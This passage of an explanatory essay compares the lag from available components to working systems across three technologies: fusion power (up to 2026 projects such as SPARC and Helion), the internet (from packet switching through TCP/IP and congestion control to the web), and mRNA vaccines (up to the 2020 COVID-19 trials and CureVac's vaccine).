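The product of density, temperature and confinement time therefore has to pass a fixed threshold. For deuterium and tritium it is about 3 × 10²¹, with density in particles per cubic meter, time in seconds and temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one kiloelectronvolt is about 12 million degrees). A magnetic reactor might hold 10²⁰ particles per cubic meter, far thinner than air, at 15 kiloelectronvolts, and would then have to keep its heat for two seconds. A laser reactor instead crushes a pellet to enormous density for much less than a billionth of a second.

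All three quantities have to be high at the same time, in the same plasma. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, chart the triple product and energy gain of experiments by date. Gain, written *Q*, is the fusion energy a plasma releases divided by the energy used to heat it. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine called a tokamak, released 16 megawatts of fusion power for 24 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of about 0.67. Almost thirty years later, no magnetic machine has passed a *Q* of 1.

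The National Ignition Facility, a laser complex at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the only machine that has released more fusion energy than it delivered to its target. On 5 December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15, a *Q* of about 1.5. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, nearly a hundred times the fusion energy released. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules. Livermore had the lasers and targets when it finished the facility in 2009, and it planned to reach ignition by 2012, but doing so took thirteen years.

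Fusion power remains unfinished partly because plasma often surprises researchers. In 1982 they found that a plasma heated past a certain level suddenly holds its heat much better, a state called H-mode. For more than forty years nobody could reliably predict how much heating that takes. A group at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne published a model that does so in 2026, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). Experimenters used H-mode for decades without the theory, so the model was not strictly a missing component. But without it, designers of larger machines had to extrapolate from smaller ones and pay for a safety margin.

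### Fusion projects in late 2026

Private fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the twelve months to July 2026 and $14.24 billion since 2021 (Tracey 2026, *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*). About 70% of the companies expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*), but the technology is still unproven at commercial scale (Marshall 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*).

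Commonwealth Fusion Systems is probably closest to a decisive test. It raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Its tokamak, SPARC, relies on magnets made from a newer kind of superconductor. Stronger magnets matter because, other things equal, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Shankland (2026), the company's head of content, wrote in August in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The design aims at a *Q* above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that and still exceed 1.

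The company has also published designs for a power plant, ARC, which it says will produce more electricity than it uses. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports that some outside researchers think only results from an operating reactor can validate the predictions, and that big engineering problems remain.

Helion Energy plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water. It had aimed to have a 50-megawatt plant generating by 2028. In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on that target, and by November the target was full power by the end of 2030 (Heatmap News, *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants*, 2026). Pacific Fusion broke ground in New Mexico in August 2026 on a $1 billion test machine meant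 to reach net energy gain by 2030 (Heatmap News, *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor*, 2026). The same month, the NNSA, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion (NNSA, 2026).

The largest public project is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France. Its managers once expected a first plasma in 2016. The schedule they announced in 2024 has research operations starting in 2034 and full deuterium-tritium operation in 2039, though ITER will not generate electricity.

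### Why one took years and the other decades

The bomb project's greater effort explains some of the difference. It cost $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money over about five years, or $6 billion to $10 billion a year. Private fusion funding in its best year was about half to three-quarters of that, split among companies building different machines. Commonwealth has more than 1,000 staff and Helion has about 800 (Stiffler, *With a headcount topping 800, Helion opens Seattle office*, 2026). Together they have about as many people as wartime Los Alamos, but no industrial complex like Oak Ridge supporting them.

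For most of fusion's history the effort was much smaller. In 1976 US planners estimated that the most generous of five budgets would produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, and that the smallest would never produce one. Actual funding was closer to the smallest. Supporters of fusion still cite this plan as evidence that a lack of money held it back. But the forecast came from people who wanted the funding, and the experience at Livermore suggests that they would have met delays that none of the budgets allowed for.

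The bomb project and fusion research also differ in what money can buy. To get more uranium-235, the Manhattan Project could add more separating units that did the same job. Fusion researchers can't reach the threshold by combining many plasmas that each fall short of it. To find out how the next plasma would behave, they have usually had to build a bigger machine, which costs billions and takes a decade or more.

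A clear test of success matters less than people often suppose. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the bomb's single goal with the several, sometimes conflicting, goals of energy research. That is true of energy policy as a whole, but fusion scientists have had a very clear target, Lawson's threshold, since 1955. Success became harder to judge at later stages. The 2022 shot passed the scientific test but, because of the electricity it used, missed the commercial one by a factor of nearly a hundred, so people could call it either a breakthrough or a failure.

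The bomb project could tolerate far more waste than fusion power can. A bomb has to work only once, and the government would accept it at almost any price. The Hiroshima bomb split only about a kilogram of its 64 kilograms of uranium, and the 1952 device could use a fission bomb to ignite its fusion fuel. A power plant has to run for years, survive constant neutron bombardment, breed its own tritium, which barely exists in nature, and sell electricity more cheaply than a gas turbine. Each of these requirements adds components that a bomb doesn't need, and nobody has yet run them all together.

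By the formula, fusion power has no integration lag yet, because its last component is not good enough and so its feasible date has not come. Commonwealth argues that the wait is nearly over for SPARC. Brandon Sorbom, its chief science officer, recalls that the plasma physicists who reviewed the early design doubted only that anyone could build the magnets. The company demonstrated a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 production magnets. Wilbur Wright similarly thought in 1901 that control was the only real problem left, but he still had to replace the lift tables and invent a theory of propellers. If SPARC passes a *Q* of 1 soon after it starts, the magnets will have been the last missing part for that milestone, and the lag from 2021 will be well under a decade, compared with thirteen years for Livermore's lasers.

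## The internet: from packet switching to a public network

The people who built the internet had computers, leased telephone lines and radio links from early on. Getting networks with different designs and owners to exchange data took them longest. By contrast, the atomic bomb could not be built until plutonium and enriched uranium were available, and fusion power still lacks a plasma that holds its heat well enough.

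### Packet switching

A telephone exchange in the 1960s held a line open throughout each call. This suited speech, but computers sent data in short bursts with long gaps between them, which left most of the line's capacity unused. Packet switching cuts the data into short blocks, labels each with its destination, and lets blocks from many users share the same lines. A small computer at each junction stores each block briefly, chooses a line and sends the block on.

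Paul Baran worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, and wanted a network that would keep working after a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), he simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and found that three or four times the minimum number of links kept nearly all the surviving stations connected. Messages would travel in blocks of about 1,024 bits, each carrying its origin, its destination and a count of how many times stations had passed it on. A station would send traffic for San Francisco along the line on which blocks from San Francisco arrived with the lowest counts, since that was probably the shortest route. If that line was busy or destroyed, the station would immediately use the next best one. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with no routing information, traffic was taking efficient routes within half a second.

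Baran had briefed Air Force audiences on parts of this in the summer of 1961, according to the preface quoted in flyingpenguin's *1964 Introduction to Distributed Communications Networks*. RAND's *Development of the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965) recommended the project to the Air Force, which never built it. In *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (1995), Lawrence Roberts, who later ran the project that built the ARPANET, blames this on the communications industry's hostility.

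Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had the same idea in 1965 without knowing of Baran's work. He wanted a better way for people to use distant computers interactively, and in 1966 he coined the word "packet". In nethistory.info's *Internet history*, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's main designers, recalls that Davies built only one node, and believes this was because Davies lacked the money for more.

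Roberts had meanwhile connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by telephone. The computers worked together easily, but the telephone network was too slow and unreliable. He then took charge of computer research at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and presented a plan for a network called the ARPANET at a conference in October 1967. A member of Davies's group also spoke there, and *ARPANET Part 2 The Packet* (2019) judges that the group was at least a year ahead of ARPA. Roberts raised the planned speed of his lines from 2.4 to 50 kilobits per second, and later used Baran's routing method as a starting point.

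The two largest computer companies that ARPA invited to bid for the switches declined because they had no small computer that was cheap enough. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) won with a Honeywell minicomputer. According to *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999), written by people who took part, BBN installed the first switch at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. A month later a computer there sent the first message to one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and by the end of the year the network had four computers.

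Roberts did not work out why packet switching had become possible until 1974. Packet switching takes more computing than a telephone circuit but less line capacity. Computing was the larger cost until about 1969, when the falling price of computers made packet switching cheaper than circuits. If it became feasible then, the integration lag to the demonstration was zero. The feasible date would be earlier for a customer like the Air Force, which wanted a network that could survive an attack and might have paid more for it.

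Communications engineers first told Roberts that the switches would run out of memory. Once the network worked, they said it would never cover its costs without a subsidy. By 1973 some research groups had no computer of their own and did all their work over the ARPANET. Roberts surveyed its users that year and calculated that without the network their computing would cost three times as much. The network was therefore useful within four years. In August 1975 Telenet, a company that BBN founded and Roberts ran, opened the first public packet service.

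### One protocol for unlike networks

By 1973 ARPA was also developing a packet radio network and a packet satellite network. Weber (2017) points out in *Born in a Van* that without a way to connect them, the agency would have ended up running three incompatible networks.

The ARPANET's own protocol, the set of rules its computers followed to exchange data, had no way to address a machine on another network and relied on the ARPANET to deliver every packet. If a packet went missing, the connection stopped, and a radio link to a vehicle loses packets whenever the vehicle enters a tunnel. Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to ARPA, asked Cerf to help him design a replacement.

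They published it as *A Protocol For Packet Network Intercommunication* (Cerf and Kahn, 1974). Networks differed in how they wrote addresses, how large a packet they accepted, how long delivery took, how they dealt with losses and how they reported faults. One solution was to translate between protocols at each border. With *n* protocols this can take a translator for every pair, or

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

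which is 45 translators for ten protocols, and Cerf and Kahn doubted that translation would always be possible. Another was for every computer to run every protocol, which they called unacceptable. They chose a single common protocol for all the computers and put a simple machine, a gateway, between each pair of neighboring networks.

Suppose a computer on network A sends a packet to one on network C, with network B in between. The sender writes the final address in a standard header, and network A adds whatever header it uses internally. The gateway between A and B reads the final address, counts the packet so the owners can bill each other, and repackages it in B's format. The gateway between B and C does the same for C. If a packet is too large for the next network, the gateway splits it, and the receiving computer joins the pieces. Each owner can keep its network's internal design and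 change it without asking anyone.

In the original design, a single protocol, TCP, handled everything, and its first version always resent lost packets. This suited file transfers, but researchers who sent speech over the network in the 1970s found that a late packet is worse than a missing one, because the listener has to wait for it. So the designers split the protocol in two. The Internet Protocol, IP, only addresses and forwards packets, and some may get lost. TCP runs on the two computers at the ends, where it puts the data in order, resends lost packets and stops a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver. A speech program can use IP without TCP. Any network that can carry IP packets can join, and people can invent new uses without changing the networks in between.

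### From a van to the whole ARPANET

Within about a year of starting, teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London had written three compatible versions of TCP. In August 1976 a group from SRI sent a report from a beer garden through a radio van and across the ARPANET. Engineers could have joined two networks with a one-off fix, so the test did little to show that TCP could work as a general standard. Virginia Strazisar of BBN, who had written the first gateway software for TCP, then spent months installing it at sites in the United States and Europe.

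The demonstration of the internet took place on 22 November 1977, three years after the paper. The van drove around the San Francisco Bay Area while its data crossed the radio network, the ARPANET and the satellite network. The data travelled through Boston, Norway and Britain and back to Southern California (The Register, 2007). More than 35 people at eight institutions had worked on the test.

The ARPANET did not switch to the new protocols for another five years. Programmers had to write the software for each kind of computer, and the Defense Department did not make the pair, known as TCP/IP, a standard until 1980. On 1 January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to switch at the same time or fall back on makeshift connections. Leiner and colleagues recall that the community planned this for several years and that it went surprisingly smoothly. By then many defense organizations were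 using the network, so 1983 is a reasonable date for when the system became useful.

The ARPANET could switch protocols on a single day because the Defense Department controlled all of it. ARPA had also paid for all three networks in the 1977 test. Cerf and Kahn had designed their protocol for networks with different owners, but for its first decade it mostly joined networks with the same owner.

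### The contest over standards

By the early 1980s the US Department of Energy, NASA and groups of universities had their own networks, most of which could not exchange data with one another. IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment each had a private standard. The official solution was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of international standards that its supporters began planning in the late 1970s. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), the internet as we know it would never have appeared if OSI had succeeded. OSI grew partly out of European research whose leaders had worked with Cerf and Kahn on a joint standard until the two Americans went their own way.

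Engineers wrote and tested TCP/IP while they were still designing it, whereas OSI's committees aimed to finish the design first, according to PC Gamer's *The internet as we know it emerged out of the protocol wars*. Ben Segal, who helped bring TCP/IP to the European physics laboratory CERN, says in the article that OSI's printed standards were expensive and the internet's were free online. Segal had backed TCP/IP, but a programmer with a network connection could indeed download the internet's standards and start work. The University of California, Berkeley, also built TCP/IP into its version of the Unix operating system, which many computer scientists already used.

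In a comment on Russell's article *OSI*, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) thinks histories of the contest dwell too much on how the standards were written. He argues that TCP/IP's head start mattered a great deal, because a network is more useful to each user when more people are on it. Public money added to the lead. In 1985 the US National Science Foundation made TCP/IP compulsory on NSFNET, its new network for universities, and spent $200 million on the program from 1986 to 1995. Universities that took the foundation's money for a connection had to open the connection to all qualified users on campus, whatever their field.

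Even companies that wanted to use TCP/IP struggled with it. In the early 1980s dozens of them added it to their products without knowing how it was supposed to work. In 1985 about 250 of their staff attended a three-day workshop with 50 of its inventors and experimenters. After three more years of meetings, 50 companies showed at a trade fair that their products worked together. Leiner and colleagues judge that TCP/IP had displaced most rival long-distance protocols by 1990, while Weber's count of 15 years from the van test gives 1992. Most of the owners therefore took 16 to 18 years to accept an interface that was on paper in 1974. No single group could bring about that acceptance, whereas the Wrights could solve their control problem in their own workshop.

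### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. A page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, would have taken half a second to send before the drop and almost seven minutes after it. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, investigated the drop with Mike Karels of the university and reported the results in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988).

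The failure came from the way TCP resends packets, not from a damaged line or switch. TCP resends a packet if no acknowledgement comes back in time. When traffic builds up, packets queue at the gateways and acknowledgements come late, so computers resend packets that are still on their way. The copies lengthen the queues, which delays more acknowledgements and produces more copies. Eventually the gateways run out of memory and drop packets, and most of what the network carries is duplicates.

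John Nagle had described all this almost three years earlier in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984). He worked for Ford Aerospace, which ran the only private long-distance network using IP and TCP. Its links ran at speeds from 1,200 bits to 10 million bits per second and were heavily loaded at busy times. Nagle's group deliberately pushed the network into collapse and found that it stayed collapsed. Adding memory to the gateways would make things worse, since longer queues mean longer delays and more duplicate packets. The ARPANET rarely had the problem because it had plenty of spare capacity and its switches could hold back a computer that sent too much. Those protections weakened as people attached other kinds of network to it.

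Early in the ARPANET's life, Kahn ran a stress test that overloaded the network and made it collapse, as he had expected. He recommended better congestion control (*Inter-Networking*, 2019). The designers improved the ARPANET, but their improvements did not protect an internet made of many networks from congestion.

Jacobson's remedy started from a principle he called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, the sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left it. Each acknowledgement shows that a packet has arrived, so the sender can use acknowledgements to time new packets.

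The sender still needs a way to start before any acknowledgements come back. The old software immediately sent as much as the receiver would accept, so a computer on a fast local network could send eight packets in a row at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line. With Jacobson's "slow start", the sender begins with a limit of one packet in transit and raises the limit by one for each acknowledgement. This limit, called the window, doubles with every round trip, so reaching a window of *W* packets takes log₂*W* round trips, or five for 32 packets.

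The sender also has to judge when a packet is lost. The standard rule was to wait about twice the average round-trip time before resending. Jacobson calculated that this would work only up to about 30% of the network's capacity. At 75% of capacity, round-trip times can vary by a factor of sixteen, and a sender following the rule will resend many packets that are only late. Jacobson's version measures the variation in round-trip times as well as the average.

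With a reliable timer, a missing acknowledgement almost always means congestion, because damage in transit destroys fewer than 1% of packets on most routes. The sender then adjusts its window by a simple rule:

$$W \to \begin{cases} W/2 & \text{when a packet is lost} \\ W+1 & \text{after each round trip without a loss} \end{cases}$$

The window shrinks quickly and grows slowly because it is easy to overload a network and hard to clear the queues afterwards. Slow start and this rule each took about three lines of code, and the gateways needed no changes. In a test between two workstations, the old software used only 35% of the available capacity and sent some of the data five times. With slow start, the software wasted no capacity on resending data. In a later version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) blamed much of the problem on how people had programmed TCP, since the "obvious" ways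 to program it could produce exactly the wrong behavior.

An engineer checking the internet's components in 1983 would have judged TCP's congestion handling good enough, and on the network of 1983 it was. How good a component must be depends on the size of the system, just as how good a steam engine had to be depended on the vehicle. Small tests could not have shown that TCP's congestion handling would be inadequate on a larger network unless someone had loaded them as heavily as Nagle's company loaded its network.

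### Why hypertext waited for the web

The writer Ted Nelson introduced the word "hypertext" in 1965 for text with links that a reader can follow. Tim Berners-Lee proposed a system of linked documents at CERN in 1989. He had the World Wide Web working by the end of 1990 and released it to the public in 1991. The Mosaic browser, which made the web easy to use and showed pictures within the text, followed in 1993.

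Nelson coined the word "hypertext" 25 years before Berners-Lee had a first working version of the Web, and a missing idea explains little of that delay. By 1969, Doug Engelbart's group at SRI had built an early hypertext system, NLS, and SRI had become the second site on the ARPANET. But the ARPANET then joined only four computers, and in September 1973 it still had only 45. Most of the networks that followed served closed groups of researchers and could not exchange data with one another, so few readers could have followed a link from one network to another.

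Readers also needed their own screens, which they got as workstations and personal computers spread in the 1980s. At first some engineers thought TCP was too large to run on a personal computer, but David Clark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a compact version that did. By 1989 the protocols and machines existed and many people were connected, and the web was working within two years.

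Berners-Lee did add an idea of his own, which was to require less of links than Nelson had. Nelson wanted links that ran in both directions and did not break. On the web, anyone can link to a page without telling its owner, but the link fails if the owner moves the page. Cerf and Kahn had made a similar choice when they required as little as possible of each network. Perhaps someone could have had Berners-Lee's idea as soon as the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983. If so, its absence accounts for at most seven of the 25 years, and the lack of networks and screens accounts for the rest. The evidence is only circumstantial, because it rests on the order of events.

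### The lag to each finish line

People call several of these systems "the internet", so the length of the lag depends on which one they choose as the endpoint. In the table, the lag starts in the year packet switching became cheaper than circuit switching and, for the joined networks, with Cerf and Kahn's paper.

| Finish line | Year | Years since cheap packet switching (1969) | Years since the joint protocol (1974) |
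|---|---|---|---|
| First ARPANET link | 1969 | 0 | – |
| Researchers rely on the ARPANET | 1973 | 4 | – |
| First public packet service | 1975 | 6 | – |
| Three unlike networks joined | 1977 | 8 | 3 |
| ARPANET switches to TCP/IP | 1983 | 14 | 9 |
| NSFNET program gets under way | 1986 | 17 | 12 |
| First working web | 1990 | 21 | 16 |
| Mosaic browser | 1993 | 24 | 19 |

The internet in the strict sense, a network of unlike networks, was demonstrated three years after Cerf and Kahn's 1974 paper and became a useful system nine years after it. The web and Mosaic were further systems with parts of their own, and the internet's later spread through the economy was diffusion. But Mosaic is closer to what most people now mean by the internet. Someone who concluded from the paper in 1974 that the hard part was over would have been right about the demonstration, but Mosaic was still nearly two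 decades away.

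## mRNA vaccines: from the first injected mRNA to COVID-19

In 1993, Frédéric Martinon and colleagues in France gave mice an experimental mRNA vaccine against influenza, and the mice developed an immune response. Nobody outside a clinical trial received an mRNA vaccine until December 2020, 27 years later. That vaccine, against COVID-19, reached the public only eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

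### How an mRNA vaccine works

To make a protein, a cell copies the gene for it into a strand of messenger RNA, or mRNA. Molecular machines called ribosomes then read the strand and assemble the protein. Older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine instead contains the instructions for a viral protein, which the recipient's own cells make.

In the COVID-19 vaccines, that protein is the spike, which the virus uses to enter human cells. Tiny lipid (fat) particles carry the mRNA into cells near the injection. The cells make spikes until their enzymes break down the mRNA, and the immune system learns to recognize the spike. If the virus arrives later, antibodies block its spikes and T cells kill the cells it has infected.

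To target another virus, a manufacturer changes the vaccine's mRNA sequence. The lipids, the factory and most of the production steps can stay the same, which is why people call the technology a platform.

### The ingredients in 1993

Biologists had known about mRNA since 1961. In 1965 Alec Bangham described liposomes, hollow spheres enclosed by a membrane like a cell's. By 1978 researchers were using them to put mRNA into mouse cells, which then made the matching protein, according to *In Vitro Transcribed RNA-Based Platform Vaccines*. In 1984 Paul Krieg, Douglas Melton and colleagues at Harvard made working mRNA in a test tube. The biochemist Katalin Karikó recalls in *Developing mRNA for therapy* (2025) that researchers could then produce mRNA for any protein whose DNA they had.

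Robert Malone later combined the Harvard method with a new liposome from the biochemist Philip Felgner. The liposome's positive charge bound it to mRNA, which is negatively charged (UCI News, *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines*, 2021). In 1989, human cells made protein from mRNA in such liposomes. A year later, Jon Wolff's group injected mRNA without lipid into the muscles of living mice, and the muscles made the protein. Martinon's 1993 vaccine packed mRNA for a flu protein into liposomes, and mice given it responded with killer T cells against influenza. *mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* counts this vaccine as the first mRNA vaccine.

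In 1993, a forecaster could have made a strong case that mRNA vaccines would arrive soon because the components already existed. Laboratories could make mRNA for any protein and wrap it in lipid, and animals injected with it would produce the protein and mount an immune response. There was also a market, since doctors already gave flu vaccines every year.

Tests in people came slowly, as the dates in *Progress and prospects of mRNA-based drugs in pre-clinical and clinical applications* show. In 1999 researchers began a trial of a cancer vaccine made of immune cells containing mRNA they had added. In 2004 Weide and colleagues first injected mRNA directly into people, who had advanced skin cancer. The German company CureVac began testing a rabies vaccine in healthy adults in 2013, twenty years after the flu experiment in mice.

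### Why the parts of 1993 were not good enough

The parts worked well enough for an experiment on mice but not for a medicine. Enzymes in blood and tissue quickly destroy unprotected mRNA. Liposomes with a permanent positive charge protected it but could damage cells. Companies also worried about production costs, according to *Breaking the mold with RNA*.

Inflammation was the least understood problem. Cells treat RNA from outside as a sign of infection, and they detect it with sensors called Toll-like receptors. This response killed many of the cells that had taken up the mRNA, which severely limited the amount of protein they made, according to *mRNA-based therapies*. A larger dose could replace the mRNA that enzymes had destroyed, but it would cause more inflammation.

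Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found a clue by comparing RNA from different sources. RNA from bacteria and RNA made in a test tube activated dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system, but most RNA from mammals did not. Transfer RNA from mammals, which has many chemical modifications, caused no detectable release of an inflammatory signal. RNA from mitochondria, which has few modifications, did activate the cells.

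In the experiment they published in 2005, Karikó, Weissman and colleagues made RNA in the test tube with modified versions of its building blocks, the nucleosides, and exposed immune cells to it. Several modifications greatly reduced the immune response. One was pseudouridine, a natural variant of uridine, the "U" in RNA. RNA with pseudouridine did not activate dendritic cells. *RNA-triggered innate immunity* gives two reasons: enzymes no longer cut the RNA into the pieces that the sensors detect, and the RNA binds poorly to the sensors. Later experiments showed that cells also made more protein from this RNA. Most developers now use a close relative, N1-methylpseudouridine, according to *Harnessing mRNA technology for ischemic heart disease*.

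Biochemists had discovered pseudouridine in the 1950s, so the missing component in 1993 was the knowledge that it mattered. Like the Wrights' system of control, pseudouridine could not have been on a list of available parts, because nobody knew it was relevant.

Better lipids solved much of the delivery problem. These ionizable lipids are positively charged in acid and nearly neutral in blood. Manufacturers mix them with RNA in acid, so that the two stick together. The resulting particles travel through the body with little charge to harm cells. When a cell swallows a particle, the particle ends up in an acidic compartment, where the lipids become positive again and help break the compartment open. In 2018 US regulators approved patisiran, which treats a rare inherited nerve disease by using such particles to carry RNA to the liver.

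Patisiran was strong evidence that the particles were safe enough for people, but its RNA is only about 20 letters long on each strand. The coronavirus spike protein has 1,273 amino acids, and each takes three letters to encode, so its mRNA must be at least 3,819 letters long. Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech used newer ionizable lipids in their vaccines.

The third advance was a way to stabilize the coronavirus spike, which changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. The most useful antibodies recognize the earlier shape, but a spike made on its own tends to change to the later one. In 2017 a group that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported that replacing two neighboring amino acids with proline, which is stiff, held the spike of the MERS coronavirus in its earlier shape. Vaccine designers made the same two changes to the COVID-19 spike in 2020.

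### Eleven months in 2020

Scientists published the sequence of the new virus in January 2020. Moderna had a vaccine design within two days, according to the Canadian magazine Maclean's. BioNTech, which was developing a flu vaccine with Pfizer, soon switched to COVID-19. Volunteers received the first doses of Moderna's vaccine in March, 64 days after the sequence became available, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*. Both vaccines entered large final-stage trials on 27 July.

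Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 44,000 people two injections, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine or a placebo. Starting a week after the second injection, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented, after adjusting for how long the researchers followed each group. They followed the vaccinated for 2,214 person-years in total and the others for 2,222:

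$$\text{efficacy} = 1 - \frac{8/2{,}214}{162/2{,}222} \approx 95\%$$

Moderna's trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers. There were 11 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1%. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2021).

Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna announced strong interim results in November, which is therefore the date of the demonstration in people. The useful system arrived a month later. Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and Canada and the United States followed within ten days. The United States authorized Moderna's a week after that. The table gives the lag from the last necessary component to the useful system, for different choices of that component.

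| Last component to become good enough | Feasible date | Lag to authorization (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccine that works in mice | 1993 | 27 years |
| Modified nucleosides | 2005 | 15 years |
| Stabilized spike | 2017 | 3 years |
| Ionizable lipids in an approved drug | 2018 | 2 years |
| Sequence of the virus | January 2020 | 11 months |

The 2018 row uses regulatory approval as the test of "good enough". Chemists had made patisiran's lipid several years earlier, so a looser test would lengthen that lag.

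Strictly, the lag for a COVID-19 vaccine is 11 months, because nobody can make a vaccine against a virus without knowing something about it. That figure includes testing and production but not the development of the platform. Someone who believed in 1993 that all the parts were ready would have waited 27 years.

### CureVac's vaccine as a test of one part

CureVac made its COVID-19 vaccine with ordinary uridine. To keep the mRNA from triggering an immune reaction, it changed the mRNA's sequence without changing the protein it encoded. Otherwise the vaccine closely resembled Pfizer and BioNTech's. It used the same stabilized spike, and the biomedical engineer Philip Santangelo considered the lipid particles practically indistinguishable, according to Scientific American's *CureVac COVID Vaccine Letdown Spotlights mRNA Design Challenges* (June 2021). Comparing the two vaccines therefore gives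 a rough idea of what modified nucleosides contributed.

CureVac's trial enrolled 39,680 people in Europe and Latin America. In *Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate*, Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues (2021) reported 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. The vaccine's efficacy was 48.2%, compared with 95% in Pfizer and BioNTech's trial. CureVac withdrew the vaccine in October 2021.

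Modified nucleosides cannot account for all of that difference, because the trials also differed in other ways. Newer variants of the virus caused most of the cases in CureVac's trial, and only 7 of the 204 cases with a known sequence came from the original lineage that the vaccine targeted. But Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine protected better against variants. British researchers found 92% protection against the Alpha variant, and a study in Qatar found about 75% against Beta.

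CureVac's trial may also have found more mild cases. Staff contacted participants twice a week to ask about symptoms, and almost 80% of the cases were mild. The vaccine's efficacy against moderate and severe disease was 70.7%. This figure is not directly comparable with Pfizer and BioNTech's 95%, because other vaccines also did better against more serious illness.

The effect of the dose is harder to separate from that of the chemistry. CureVac used 12 micrograms of mRNA, compared with 30 in Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and 100 in Moderna's. Peter Kremsner, who led the trial, at first blamed the low dose. According to EATG's *What went wrong with CureVac’s highly anticipated new mRNA vaccine for COVID-19?*, he later said he was unsure whether it was the dose, the natural uridine or both. In the first trial, doses above 12 micrograms had caused too many headaches, chills and other side effects.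 *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* explains that developers kept the dose low because unmodified mRNA is thought to provoke a stronger innate immune response. If so, modified nucleosides helped partly by making a larger dose tolerable.

Better design can make up for some of the difference. In *Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*, Gebre, Rauch and colleagues (2021) tested the second version of CureVac's vaccine on macaques. It kept the first version's ordinary uridine, lipids and 12-microgram dose but had new non-coding regions, which sit on either side of the protein's instructions and affect how much protein a cell makes. Eight weeks after the first dose, the typical level of virus-blocking antibodies was 24 times as high as with the first version. Peak antibody levels were similar to those from 30 micrograms of Pfizer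 and BioNTech's vaccine.

The macaque study is weak evidence about people because it had only six animals per vaccine. But it suggests that modified nucleosides are not a component in the strict sense, because an mRNA vaccine might work well without them. Developers found the modification first, though, and it made the rest of the design easier. CureVac later tested modified and unmodified mRNA in people and chose the modified form for its COVID-19 and flu vaccines.

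### Why 2020 was so fast

Moderna and BioNTech could start almost at once because they already had a platform. Otherwise, they would have had to find a lipid and a way to calm the immune response during the pandemic. Developers didn't need mRNA to move quickly, though. On 30 December 2020, four weeks after authorizing the first mRNA vaccine, Britain authorized the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless cold virus to carry the gene for the spike. At about the same time, China approved a vaccine made from killed virus, a much older method. Those developers also had platforms, so 2020 shows the value of a proven method more than the value of mRNA in particular.

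Governments reduced companies' financial risk by ordering vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The European Union agreed to buy 405 million doses of CureVac's vaccine if regulators approved it, and Germany paid 300 million euros for 23% of the company, according to AFP's *Germany's CureVac ditches first-generation COVID jab* (2021). These commitments let companies prepare for mass production during the trials. In terms of the ingredients argument, governments made sure that someone would pay. This did not make CureVac's vaccine work, and the EU's order lapsed when the company withdrew the vaccine.

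Companies also overlapped trial stages. They would usually finish one stage, then pause to analyze results and raise money before starting the next. Moderna went from its first volunteer to its final-stage trial in 133 days. CureVac planned to enroll its last group without a break if early safety data looked acceptable, and an independent board checked data from about 1,800 people before the trial expanded. Overlapping the stages risked wasting money on later ones.

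High infection rates shortened the trials because researchers can measure efficacy only after enough participants have fallen ill. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them on placebo, a fraction *r* of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the vaccine has efficacy *E*. Then

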